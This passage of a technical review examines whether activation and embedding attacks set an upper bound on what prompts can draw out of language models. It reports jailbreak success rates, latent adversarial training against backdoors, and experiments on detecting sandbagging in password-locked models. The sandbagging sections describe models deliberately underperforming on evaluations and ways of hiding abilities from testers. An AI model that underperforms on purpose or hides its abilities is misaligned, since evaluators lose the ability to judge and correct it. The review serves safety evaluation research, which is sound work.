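Other ways of getting from vectors to text show that this happens. Schwinn and colleagues used a universal embedding attack to make Llama-2 write jailbreak prompts, then tried those prompts on the ordinary model. With 200 prompts per request, 43.6% of requests succeeded. Without the attack, the model generally declined to write such prompts, and none succeeded. *LARGO* (Li, Wang and Mao, 2025) also derived text from successful vectors without relying on the nearest tokens, and succeeded on 42% to 86% of requests, depending on the model and test. *Reward Under Attack* (2026), which concerns models that grade other models' reasoning, avoids a sudden projection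 by gradually pushing each position towards a single token during the search.

The brute-force check from 2023 would work here too. A tester could run an embedding attack on a password-locked model whose password is known. If the embeddings unlock the model but their nearest tokens don't, projection has missed a prompt that is known to exist. If a method often fails this check, its failure on a model that may have no working prompt is weak evidence that none exists.

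A successful projection is much more informative than a failed one, because it gives the tester an actual prompt, whose score is a lower bound on P. After a failure, P could still be anywhere between the best known prompt's score and 100%. An evaluator who dismisses a high embedding score because the nearest tokens didn't elicit the behavior is again relying on a failed search for prompts, which is the problem activation attacks were supposed to solve.

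### The gap in 2026

Li, Fung and colleagues also measured how far embedding attacks exceed token searches. They compared their new attack with the one from *Soft Prompt Threats*, with GCG, and with BEAST, another token search. An answer counted as harmful only if GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both judged it so. These are the results on 520 requests:

| Model | New embedding attack | Older embedding attack | GCG | BEAST |
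|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 78.7% | 46.2% | 29.0% | 24.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 71.7% | 49.2% | 37.5% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.7% | 18.3% | 8.5% | 4.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75.6% | 18.1% | 23.5% | 15.2% |

The older embedding attack scored 18% on Llama-3.2, about five points below GCG. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may be chance, but the embedding attack did not clearly beat even this one known prompt attack. A tester who had run only the embedding attack would have reported 18% as the ceiling for prompts, though GCG's prompts scored higher. The new attack reached 75.6%, which shows that embeddings could elicit far more and that the older attack's low score came from a weak search.

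Checking only for refusal phrases could have hidden this. On the same model, 82.7% of the answers under the older attack contained no standard refusal phrase, but the judges found only 18.1% harmful. The rest included empty or repetitive text.

On Qwen3, the new attack leads GCG by 64 points. Part of that lead comes from making up to four passes at each request, with a different target each time. The later passes raised the new attack's success on the refusal-phrase measure from 19% to 39%. The rest of the lead could mean that embeddings can affect Qwen3 in ways that no prompt can, or that GCG searches poorly on this model. In 2024, a hand-adapted template closed a gap of about the same size on Llama-2.

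The attack is recent, but the four models it was tested on are older. They have between 3 and 7 billion parameters, and two date from 2023. The gap could be quite different on a frontier model. Such a model can follow longer and more elaborate prompts, which would raise P, but it may also have much stronger training against jailbreaks, which would lower P.

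## What training against activation attacks shows

Latent adversarial training (LAT), the method Casper and colleagues tried, also indirectly tests whether activation attacks can bound what prompts elicit. If these attacks cover the failures that prompts cause, a model trained to resist them should also resist prompts that were not in its training data.

### One training step

Let f be the part of the model below the attacked layer and g the part above it. For a prompt x, the developer wants the answer y. The loss, L, is low when the model is likely to give that answer. LAT looks for weights θ that achieve

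min over θ of Σ [ max over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The sum runs over the training prompts, and each prompt gets its own perturbation δ, whose size may not exceed ε. For a harmful request that the model should refuse, one step goes like this:

1. The model processes the request up to the chosen layer.
2. The attacker makes several small changes to the activations, each chosen to raise the loss, and scales the total back whenever it grows beyond ε.
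3. With the perturbation held fixed, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make a refusal more likely.
4. In most versions, the algorithm also trains on harmless requests, so that the model stays useful.

The next step needs a new search, because the old perturbation may not work on the new weights.

A toy model shows why this training should include harmless requests. Its log-odds of refusing are 2u + b, where u is a single activation and b starts at zero. The model refuses a harmful request, with u = 2, 98% of the time and a harmless one, with u = −2, 2% of the time. An attacker who can change u by up to 3 can lower it to −1 on the harmful request, which cuts refusals to 12%. Raising b to 4 brings refusals under attack back up to 88%, but the model then also refuses half of all harmless requests. A real network can do better by moving the activations for the two kinds of request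 further apart, and training on harmless requests pushes it to do so.

Casper and colleagues used untargeted attacks, which push the model away from the desired answer without favouring any other. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduced targeted LAT, in which the attacker pushes the model towards a particular harmful answer. In the paper's jailbreak experiments, the attacker also pushes the model away from the refusal.

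Neither team had a theory for choosing the layer or the limit. Casper and colleagues tried several layers and kept those that gave good results on both ordinary and attacked inputs, which in language models were early layers, such as layer 4 of 32. A developer can't choose a layer this way for an attack that nobody has seen. Sheshadri and colleagues got better results by attacking four evenly spaced layers at once, each with its own limit. They also chose the limits by trial. They perturbed activations only at the prompt's positions, so their attacks have the gap for long answers described earlier.

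### What the test can show

If a trained model withstands an activation attack but an unseen prompt succeeds, a tester who used the attack to bound what prompts can elicit would have set the bound too low. Either the attack was allowed too narrow a set of activation changes, or its search was too weak to find one that worked.

If the unseen prompts fail, we learn less, because the training might have made the model refuse more readily in general even without the activation attacks. A fair comparison therefore needs a second model that gets the same training without the attacks.

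### Unseen attacks and planted backdoors

Casper and colleagues planted backdoors, or trojans, in three kinds of model. These are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input sets off. They then trained the models further on clean data while applying LAT, attacks on the input (embedding attacks, for the language models) or random changes to activations. This further training included neither the triggers nor the kinds of attack used in the final test.

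LAT did best on images. The researchers tested an image classifier on 18 unseen kinds of attack and measured the trade-off between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy under attack. LAT improved this trade-off 68% more than training against input attacks did. On a text classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, its advantage was only 1.1% against adversarial examples written by people and 1.0% against backdoors.

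The third model was Llama-2-7B, with eight backdoors that each made it produce a nonsense string when its input contained a certain keyword. LAT weakened the backdoors more than embedding attacks did with one training dataset, and less with another. With some settings, LAT, embedding attacks and random changes all made the backdoors stronger. In the image experiments, training on input attacks also left most versions of the classifier more vulnerable to the unseen attacks than before.

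These results, particularly those for language models, are stronger evidence that LAT works as a training method than that activation attacks bound what prompts can elicit. The experiments included no jailbreaks, and for Llama-2 the researchers measured the probability of the unwanted text but did not check whether the model produced it.

### Jailbreaks, hidden triggers and forgotten knowledge

Sheshadri and colleagues did test jailbreaks. They trained Llama-3-8B to refuse harmful requests, then trained another version that also faced embedding attacks and activation attacks at later layers. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded:

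| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with continuous attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR (a second model rewrites the request) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilled answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt (token search) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG (token search) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples, combined with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

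Ordinary refusal training produced much of the drop in attack success shown in the last column, including 84% of the drop for GCG. The continuous attacks account for the difference between the last two columns, which is largest for PAIR, at 11 points. Since the researchers used embedding attacks and later-layer attacks together on this model, we can't tell how much the later layers contributed.

The absolute success rates are also uncertain. PAIR's success rate on the original model was 54% under a different automated grader, though the comparison between training methods was much the same. The researchers still found a jailbreak for the trained model by hand, by presenting a harmful request as curiosity about twentieth-century history.

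Untargeted LAT did about as well as targeted LAT against some of these attacks, but much worse against GCG and prefilled answers. So even with the same model and the same kind of access, the attacker's objective affects which prompts the training protects against.

The backdoor experiments more closely resemble the problem of a prompt that nobody thinks of. Another team had planted a backdoor in each of five language models, so that a secret keyword made the model answer harmful requests. Without using the keywords, Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models to prefer harmless answers, both with and without LAT. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores.

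For one keyword, the score was −12.9 before training, −8.7 after ordinary preference training and 2.7 with LAT added. The weakest result was for a keyword whose score was −4.6 before training, −4.3 after ordinary training and 0.0 with LAT added. The model trained with LAT scored 3.9 without that keyword, which suggests that the backdoor still had some effect.

LAT was far less reliable against the nonsense backdoors in Casper and colleagues' experiments. One likely reason is that Sheshadri and colleagues' attack searched for harmful answers, which the keywords unlocked, whereas nothing steers an untargeted attack towards a nonsense string. If so, an activation attack can stand in for an unknown trigger when the tester knows roughly what behaviour to look for. This is encouraging for dangerous-capability evaluations, where the tester usually knows that.

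The best evidence on abilities, rather than refusals, comes from unlearning. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B to forget weapons-related biology by penalising correct predictions of text on the subject. Its score on WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice test described earlier, fell from 62.5% to 37.4%. When they added LAT to the training, it fell to 26.9%, close to what guessing would give. They then fine-tuned the models for up to 20 steps on the same two examples. The score rose to 63.0% for the model trained without LAT, a complete recovery, and to 55.4% for the LAT model.

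Two examples can't teach a model biology, so the LAT model must have kept much of its knowledge. LAT made that knowledge harder to reach with ordinary questions and somewhat harder to recover by fine-tuning. Across all the unlearning methods tested and both subjects (biology and cybersecurity), fine-tuning closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model when LAT wasn't used and 59.9% when it was.

### Training on embeddings, testing on text

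Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, asked directly whether robustness to continuous attacks carries over to text. They trained five small models against embedding attacks of limited size. Training against GCG prompts instead would have taken at least 299 times as much computation. They then ran text attacks on 40 harmful requests, including GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreaks by trial and selection. Each cell shows success before and after training:

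| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% |
| Phi-3-mini | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | 75% → 5% | 60% → 0% | 87.5% → 10% |
| Llama-2-7B | 42.5% → 5% | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

The training contained no text attacks, so the large falls in the GCG column show that robustness to embedding attacks transferred to text attacks. A control confirms that the embedding attacks caused these falls. A second training method, which compares preferred and rejected answers, cut GCG's success rate on Gemma from 70% to 17.5%. The same method without embedding attacks cut it by only 2.5 points, or one request out of 40.

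Transfer to PAIR was much less reliable. On Mistral, PAIR succeeded on 36 of the 40 requests before training and 31 after. GCG adds a string of odd tokens to a request, whereas PAIR can recast the request as a different kind of conversation. A small change to the original request's embeddings may resemble GCG's effect more than PAIR's. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because the training protected Zephyr well against both attacks.

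Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the embedding attack and its loss under GCG, and suggest evaluating robustness with continuous attacks because they take less compute. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models were all versions of Gemma and the reported p-value of 0.0075 is what a standard test gives for only four data points. A tester also could not have used a correlation with GCG to predict PAIR's 31 successes on Mistral.

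### Stronger tests in 2025 and 2026

An attacker needs only one method that works. *MixAT* (2025) therefore counts a request as broken if at least one of several attacks succeeds on it. The attacks include GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, jailbreaks written by people, and persuasive rewrites of the request. By that measure, models trained only against continuous attacks did badly:

| Model | No extra training | Embedding attacks | LAT | Embedding attacks on rewritten requests |
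|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 100% | 67.5% | 97.5% | 15% |
| Llama-3-8B | 90% | 82.5% | 67.5% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 92.5% | 75% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 82.5% | not tested | 7.5% |

The researchers trained all the defended models in this table themselves. They also tested the LAT version of Llama-3 that Sheshadri and colleagues released. It did better, at 40%, but the researchers could not reproduce that result with the published code. Another LAT version of Zephyr scored 52.5%, but its accuracy on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge, fell to 23%, no better than guessing.

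The protection varied widely between attacks, which the totals don't show. On Qwen2.5-14B, training on embedding attacks cut GCG's success rate from 70% to 5% and the success rate of human-written jailbreaks from 100% to 2.5%, but it cut PAIR's only from 82.5% to 72.5%. On Llama-3, PAIR's success rate rose slightly after the same training, from 67.5% to 70%. A tester who saw only the GCG results would have thought both models fairly safe.

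Training on text alone also left gaps. A version of Llama-3 trained on persuasive rewrites resisted them almost completely, but GCG still succeeded on 52.5% of requests. The method in the table's last column combines the two kinds of training by rewriting a request, then attacking the embeddings of the rewritten version. The continuous attack can then search near many different texts, including some far from the original request.

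This suggests that a limit on an attack's size excludes important failures when the attack always starts from the plain request. A tester could raise the limit, which makes the bound looser, or run limited attacks from many starting texts. The tester would still have to think of useful starting texts, but these don't have to be jailbreaks that already work.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) reach a similar diagnosis in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. They note that adversarially trained models still fail when a user puts a request in the past tense or translates it into another language, and they argue that this happens because the training covers too little of the range of prompts people write. They use a second language model to generate more varied requests, then apply continuous attacks to those.

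The gains from LAT can also be small when a model already has another strong defence. O'Brien and colleagues added LAT at six layers to circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. Circuit breaking performed about equally well overall with and without LAT, although the version with LAT tended to resist some input attacks better.

### One attack or many

The most recent test, *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), points to a different weakness in targeted LAT. It pushes the model towards one fixed harmful answer for each request, which mostly trains the model against straightforward compliance. Real jailbreaks also lead models to misbehave through role-play, other languages or computer code.

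The researchers scored answers from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. On Llama-3-8B, targeted LAT cut GCG's average score from 29.8 to 4.5. But the score for CodeChameleon, an attack that disguises requests as coding tasks, fell only from 22.3 to 19.2. Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B showed the same pattern. LAT also made the models more likely to refuse harmless requests that sounded dangerous. On Llama-3, the refusal rate for these requests rose from 10% to 38%.

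Their alternative learns many perturbation directions at an early layer without using a target answer. It trains them to produce changes at a later layer that are large and differ from one another. It does this by maximising the nuclear norm of those changes, which increases with both their size and their differences. Two changes of length 3 have a nuclear norm of 6 if they are at right angles, but only about 4.2 if they are identical. The learned directions made the model misbehave in several ways, including through code and role-play, although the researchers had supplied only plain harmful requests.

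Training against these directions reduced CodeChameleon's score to 8.3 on Llama-3 and to 6.3 and 8.9 on the other two models. The variety of the directions seems to have mattered more than their number. In a separate comparison on Qwen, training on the 64 most dissimilar directions protected the model as well as training on all 512, while training on a single targeted direction left it much more vulnerable.

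This supports the idea that activation attacks can cover prompts, because at least part of the earlier gap came from the choice of attack. It also shows a weakness in evaluations that rely on one attack. A tester who pushes a model only towards "Yes, here is how" may get a low score from a model that would comply in code. Running several attacks that push the model in different directions and reporting the highest score would be more cautious. Even the varied training did not reduce CodeChameleon's score to zero, so it did not cover everything that prompt attack does.

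### When the test becomes the training

If a developer trains a model against the same activation attack that an evaluator later uses, the attack's score becomes much less useful as a bound on what prompts can elicit. Suppose an activation attack scores 80% on a model and the best prompt scores 60%, and training against the attack lowers these scores to 10% and 40%. The model is safer, but the attack's score has gone from 20 points above the best prompt's score to 30 points below it. This can happen even if the two scores are correlated across ordinary models, because the training changes the relationship between them.

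*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) shows how training can change the result of a standard activation attack. The researchers compared an ordinary Llama-2-7B chat model with versions trained with embedding attacks or with LAT at layer 4. For each model, they calculated a refusal vector by taking the difference between its mean activations on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. They then removed the component along that vector from the activations at every layer and position, and counted how many of 520 harmful requests the model still refused.

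LAT had concentrated the difference between harmful and harmless requests in fewer directions. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the LAT model, compared with 54% in the ordinary model and 49% in the one trained on embedding attacks. A vector from the LAT model might therefore capture refusal more completely. The researchers tried exchanging vectors between models, with these refusal rates:

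| Model under attack | Its own vector | The ordinary model's vector | The LAT model's vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Trained on embedding attacks | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| Trained with LAT | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT makes a model more vulnerable to its own vector. But the comparison with the ordinary model is inconclusive, because the gap between 16.9% and 20.4% is small enough to be due to chance. When the models are attacked with the same vector, the results suggest the opposite ranking. Against the strongest available vector, the LAT model refused most often and the ordinary model least often.

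The result for the model trained on embedding attacks is the most useful warning for evaluators. Under the standard attack, which used the model's own vector, it still refused 38% of requests and looked the most robust of the three. When the attack used the LAT model's vector instead, it refused only 14%. It had looked robust largely because its own vector poorly captured how it refuses. The experiment covers one small model and one kind of attack, but it shows that an activation attack can look weak because training made the usual way of constructing it less effective.

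Training can also flatten or distort the loss around ordinary activations, which may stop the search early even though a harmful perturbation remains within the limit. This problem is known as gradient obfuscation. Xhonneux and colleagues checked for it by removing the size limit from their embedding attack. The attack then broke every model they had trained, so the search still worked. With the limit used in training, however, the trained models were more robust than the originals.

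That check also shows how much the limit matters. On Phi-3-mini trained with the paper's preference method, GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR failed on all 40 requests, but a prompt containing 64 examples of compliance succeeded on 17.5%. The unlimited attack succeeded on every request, which is consistent with any P from 17.5% to 100%. The limited attack succeeded less often, but the developer had trained the model to withstand that same attack.

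An evaluator can avoid part of this problem by testing with attacks that the developer did not train against, such as attacks on a different layer, attacks with another objective, vectors from a related model or brief fine-tuning. Steering, for example, still succeeded on 91% of requests in Mishra and colleagues' test of a LAT model. The evaluator should also optimise each attack on the finished model, because attacks computed on an older version appear to miss weaknesses in the new one. In *MixAT*, computing all the training attacks in advance on the original Llama-3, instead of updating them as the model changed, raised the share of requests on which an attack succeeded from 25% to 52.5%.

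The most reassuring result would be a model that withstands new activation attacks free enough to cover a wide range of prompts, and then withstands a long search for prompts that make it fail. None of these experiments has produced such a model. When Xhonneux and colleagues gave their attack full freedom at the first layer, where the containment proof applies, every trained model failed.

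## What activation changes reveal about sandbagging

A model can also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. A sandbagging model may give plausible wrong answers instead of refusing, so OpenAI's correction, which counts refusals as correct, would miss it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this could arise. A developer might train a model to cheat an evaluation. Shallow unlearning might hide a dangerous ability without removing it. Training against refusals might stop a model from refusing openly but leave it underperforming less obviously. A more capable model might also underperform as a strategy of its own.

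As Taylor and colleagues recount, *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2024) showed that a prompt can make language models sandbag, underperforming specifically on dangerous-capability tests.

### Why failed prompts are weak evidence

Suppose a model has an ability, and each prompt a tester tries has an independent 5% chance of bringing it out. The chance that 100 prompts all fail is about 0.6%, so 100 failures are good evidence that the model lacks the ability. But if the model would show the ability only when the prompt contains a secret password, 100 ordinary prompts will almost certainly fail whether or not it has the ability, so the tester learns almost nothing from them.

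An activation attack might get around this. If a model performs well only under some condition, such as seeing a password, it has to compute whether the condition holds, and its activations contain the result. A tester who overwrites that result doesn't need the password, just as Jermyn's Surgeon didn't need the factors of RSA-2048.

### Models with a known hidden ability

To test whether activation attacks can bound what prompts can elicit, researchers need models whose true ability they know. The easiest way to get one is to tell an ordinary model to do badly, but it may not comply. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) instructed three small models to underperform on 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7%, while Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini each lost less than three percentage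 points.

Password-locked models are trained to sandbag. The Redwood Research post *Password-locked models* proposed them partly to test evaluations on models that "aren't trying". In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to answer as well as they could when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't.

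The password is a prompt, so each of these models' score with its password is a lower bound on P. A tester without the password would have almost no chance of finding that bound, and ordinary models don't come with one like it. If an activation attack scores lower than the model does with the password, the attack is not a conservative bound for that model.

The password must not help with the task itself. Greenblatt and colleagues count an ability as the model's own only if a "reasonable" prompt brings it out. If the task is to translate French words into English, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but including a French–English dictionary in the prompt is not.

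They locked models with about 7 billion parameters on programming, mathematics, criticism of faulty code, and the multiple-choice test MMLU. They then tried to unlock the models by fine-tuning them without the password. On tasks with long answers, one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Recovering it on MMLU took a few hundred examples. Training on one subject usually unlocked others too, even when each had its own password.

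Fine-tuning worked less well when the demonstrations came from a weaker model, Llama-7B. Performance often stayed well below the score with the password, however many examples the researchers used. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to grade answers, recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and code criticism. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model seldom produced a correct solution to reward. The same difficulty could affect a dangerous-capability test if the hidden ability exceeds what the evaluators can demonstrate.

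### Steering against a lock

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared prompting, steering and fine-tuning on models with hidden abilities. Some were ordinary password-locked models, and others were versions hardened with circuit breaking. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) says the study found that prompting and fine-tuning could elicit the hidden abilities but steering could not. Taylor and colleagues describe the result more narrowly, saying that steering failed on the circuit-broken models.

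On either reading, this is a counterexample to using a steering score as a ceiling. Some prompts elicited more than steering did, so the steering score was below P.

The steering might have failed because no permitted change could unlock the models, or because the researchers used the wrong change. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* supports the second explanation for password-locked models. Instead of adding the same vector to every state, the newer method sets a state's coordinate along a chosen direction to a fixed target. If v is a direction of length one, h is the current state and t* is the target, the new state is

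h′ = h + (t* − v·h)v

Here v·h is the state's current coordinate along v. The paper finds that the locks behave like gates with a threshold. Suppose a lock opens when this coordinate reaches 5, and two questions produce values of 1 and 3. Adding 2 unlocks only the second question. Adding 4 unlocks both but pushes the second to 7, which may disrupt the rest of the computation. Setting the coordinate to 5 unlocks both without overshooting.

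This method matched fine-tuning on multiple-choice reasoning in password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, from three architecture families. It also elicited programming ability from three locked code models. It doesn't require correct answers, and a direction fitted on one dataset worked equally well on another. These results don't show whether it would also unlock circuit-broken models.

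A was therefore high for these password-locked models, and a weak attack had fallen far short of it. An evaluator in 2025 who tried only the older kind of steering could have reported a ceiling that was much too low, and the low score would have looked the same as a real lack of ability.

Other work looks for better interventions. *Activation Flow* (2026) proposes manufacturing activations for steering. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) tries to find the part of the computation that causes the underperformance, and *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) intervenes on groups of attention heads. If a tester can find where the underperformance arises, a small attack there may recover more capability than a large one elsewhere.

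Text-based methods sometimes uncover what a model is hiding better than methods that use its internal states. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) tested both kinds on three families of models that researchers had trained to hide facts. For two of the families, the best methods were prefilling the model's answer and having it write the user's side of the conversation. Methods that used internal states did best on the third. Such methods can read activations without changing them, so this is only indirect evidence about activation attacks.

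### The auditing games

In the experiments so far, the researchers knew which models had hidden abilities. Taylor and colleagues instead ran a game in which a red team prepared five models and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tasks.

Two of the models were password-locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, while Oak underperformed only on a set of hacking exercises in which the model uses software tools to find a hidden piece of text. The remaining three models were benign. The blue team had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them, then another 80 in which it could train them.

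The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it was confident that Cedar was the only model fit for deployment.

The blue team spent much of the first phase prompting the models, using worked examples and sixteen system prompts, which are instructions placed before the conversation. Cedar improved less than some of the benign models, although its password would have raised its score on a set of reasoning tasks by 15 points. Prompting raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by eight points, and the team correctly became suspicious of Oak.

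The blue team also used probes, simple classifiers trained to recognise deception in a model's activations. Probe scores were higher for Cedar than for the trusted comparison model on many tasks, and they fell when the researchers supplied the password after the game. But the probes didn't catch Oak and produced false alarms on benign models, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to act on their results.

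A probe reads activations without changing them, so these results don't show whether an activation attack would have unlocked either model. The teams did not try steering. After the game, they used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into more interpretable features, and found some features related to errors and refusals. Taylor and colleagues suggest changing such features to see whether performance improves, which would be an activation attack.

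Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration worked far better. The table shows the tasks on which the two models were sandbagging, including two on which Cedar's gap was under ten points:

| Model and task | No attack | With the password | After one demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, reasoning | 75% | 90% | 92% |
| Cedar, code completion | 44% | 48% | 53% |
| Cedar, hacking exercises | 31% | 58% | 59% |
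| Cedar, science questions | 37% | 45% | 54% |
| Cedar, noughts and crosses | 59% | 96% | 100% |
| Oak, hacking exercises | 28% | 41% | 64% |

In all six cases, the fine-tuned model did at least as well as the password-unlocked one. The comparison slightly favours fine-tuning because the researchers reported the best of several saved copies. In noughts and crosses, the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the demonstration's moves.

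The Oak result shows why even a known password gives only a lower bound on P. Oak scored 41% with its password, but the original Llama model scored 56% without any attack. Locking may have damaged the model, or the password may not have fully unlocked it, in which case some other prompt might have done better.

The blue team also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests. Earlier studies had found that this could remove sandbagging, but neither locked model improved. A "helpful-only" model, like the one OpenAI uses for its most sensitive biology tests, might therefore still sandbag.

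Fine-tuning also could not reliably distinguish sandbagging from ordinary under-elicitation, where a model does badly because nobody has found the right way to ask. Fine-tuning on one demonstration raised a benign model's score on the science questions from 55% to 65%, and the trusted comparison model's score on the reasoning tasks from 61% to 71%. These gains would be false alarms to an investigator looking for deception, but they would still be useful to an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do.

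### Random noise

Fine-tuning needs at least one correct answer. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice et al., 2024) proposes a method that involves no training, which is to add random noise to the model's weights and test it on multiple-choice questions. The noise may disrupt whatever makes the model underperform before it does much damage to the underlying ability. If so, a sandbagging model improves, whereas an ordinary one tends to get worse.

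This attack adds noise to the model's weights, although people often discuss it together with activation attacks. Success with this method does not show that adding noise to the activations would work.

Taylor and colleagues tried a version of the method on Cedar and Oak after the game. They measured success with the improvement ratio:

ξ = highest accuracy at any noise level, in any run / average accuracy without noise

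The ratio was typically about 2 in models that had merely been told to sandbag. On Cedar, it reached 1.25 for both the reasoning tasks and the science questions. If those runs started from the scores in the table, the best ones reached about 94% on the reasoning tasks and 46% on the science questions, close to what the password elicits. But these were the best results, and the method was inconsistent. The average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where they were performing well.

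Ratios slightly above 1 are hard to interpret, because the formula uses the highest-scoring run, which may just be lucky. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and noise doesn't change those odds. The best of 20 runs will typically score about 59%, for a ratio of 1.19.

Noise also could not show why a model was underperforming. The ratio correlated at 0.74 with how far a model had fallen below the original Llama on the same task. The pattern was similar with and without the password, so the effect of noise seems to reflect under-elicitation in general.

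The post *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* tested adding noise to a model's activations. When the prompt told Qwen2.5-7B to answer like a toddler who always makes mistakes, noise at an early layer made it much better at arithmetic questions answered without showing its work. The improvement was only moderate when the model reasoned step by step.

Noise did far worse on a password-locked mathematics model from Greenblatt and colleagues, tested on 32 problems that require written reasoning. It produced no improvement when the model always chose its most likely next token, and even the best of 100 noise vectors helped only a little when the model sampled tokens according to their probabilities. Adding noise during reinforcement learning didn't help either.

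MELBO trains vectors to have a large effect on a model's later activations, without being given any answers. In a comment on the post, one of MELBO's developers reported that such a vector raised a password-locked model's score on the same mathematics benchmark from 3% to 23%. A tester who had tried only random noise might have reported 3% as the ceiling.

### What a rise shows and what a flat score shows

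If a universal perturbation raises a model's score on held-out questions by more than luck would explain, that is evidence that the model has an ability it wasn't showing. A rise caused by random noise is especially convincing because the noise contains no information about the answers. Even choosing the best of 100 random vectors adds at most about 6.6 bits of information, far fewer than the 120 needed to specify the answers to a 60-question test.

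The rise does not show that a prompt could produce the same effect. In a password-locked model, we know a prompt can, because the researchers built in the password. In other models, the rise gives the tester good reason to search for such a prompt.

A flat score is much harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or the tester may have attacked the wrong layer, chosen the wrong direction, set too small a limit or used a method that doesn't work on this kind of lock. A flat score is stronger evidence that the ability is missing if the method usually recovers abilities that are there.

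Suppose that 20% of models like the one under test hide an ability, and that an attack also raises the scores of 10% of models that hide nothing:

| Share of hidden abilities the attack recovers | Chance of a hidden ability after a rise | Chance after a flat score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 43% | 16% |
| 60% | 60% | 10% |
| 90% | 69% | 3% |

With the weakest attack, a flat score lowers the chance of a hidden ability only from 20% to 16%. A rise is more informative, especially if false alarms are rare. If better checks cut the false alarm rate from 10% to 1%, a rise under the weakest attack would mean an 88% chance of a hidden ability, while a flat score would still leave a 15% chance. A weak attack can therefore help testers find hidden abilities even if it is almost useless for ruling them out.

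### Calibrating an attack with planted abilities

A tester can estimate how often an attack recovers hidden abilities by planting some. One way is to take copies of the model under test, lock each on a harmless subject, and give them to colleagues who don't know the passwords. The colleagues run exactly the attack they plan to use in the real evaluation, with the same layers, limits and computing budget. The tester then calculates how much of the hidden performance they recovered:

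share recovered = (score under attack − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a locked model scores 25% without its password, 65% with it, and 57% under the attack, the attack has recovered 80% of the password's gain. The tester can also run the prompt with and without the password and measure how far the activations move at each layer. If the attack's size limit rules out a change that large, the limit may be too tight.

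An attack's usual recovery rate can help correct a real score, but only if the attack recovers some of the hidden ability. Suppose an attack usually recovers 80% of the difference between a model's sandbagged score and its full-ability score. If it raises a new model's score from 25% to 41%, the full ability might be about 45%, since 16 divided by 0.8 is 20. If the attack recovers nothing, the corrected score is still 25%, however much ability is hidden.

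The tester therefore also needs to know how often the attack fails outright, which requires testing it on many planted models. If it succeeds on all of ten independent models, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that upper bound to 5% takes 59 successes with no failures. The calibration should include models that never learned the subject, to measure how often scores rise when there is nothing to recover.

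### How artificial sandbaggers can mislead

All of this assumes that real hidden abilities resemble planted ones, and there is reason to doubt it. Researchers usually add a lock through brief fine-tuning at the end of training, which may change the model only superficially. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained very small models from scratch with the lock already in place, and these took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked by fine-tuning.

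A password is also an unusually simple condition. A model could check for it with a single internal switch, the kind that a single direction in activation space can override. A real model's underperformance might depend on its situation in more complicated ways. Greenblatt and colleagues add that, when given the password, their locked models imitate a model specially trained to do the task well, which may make the hidden behaviour easier to elicit than it would normally be.

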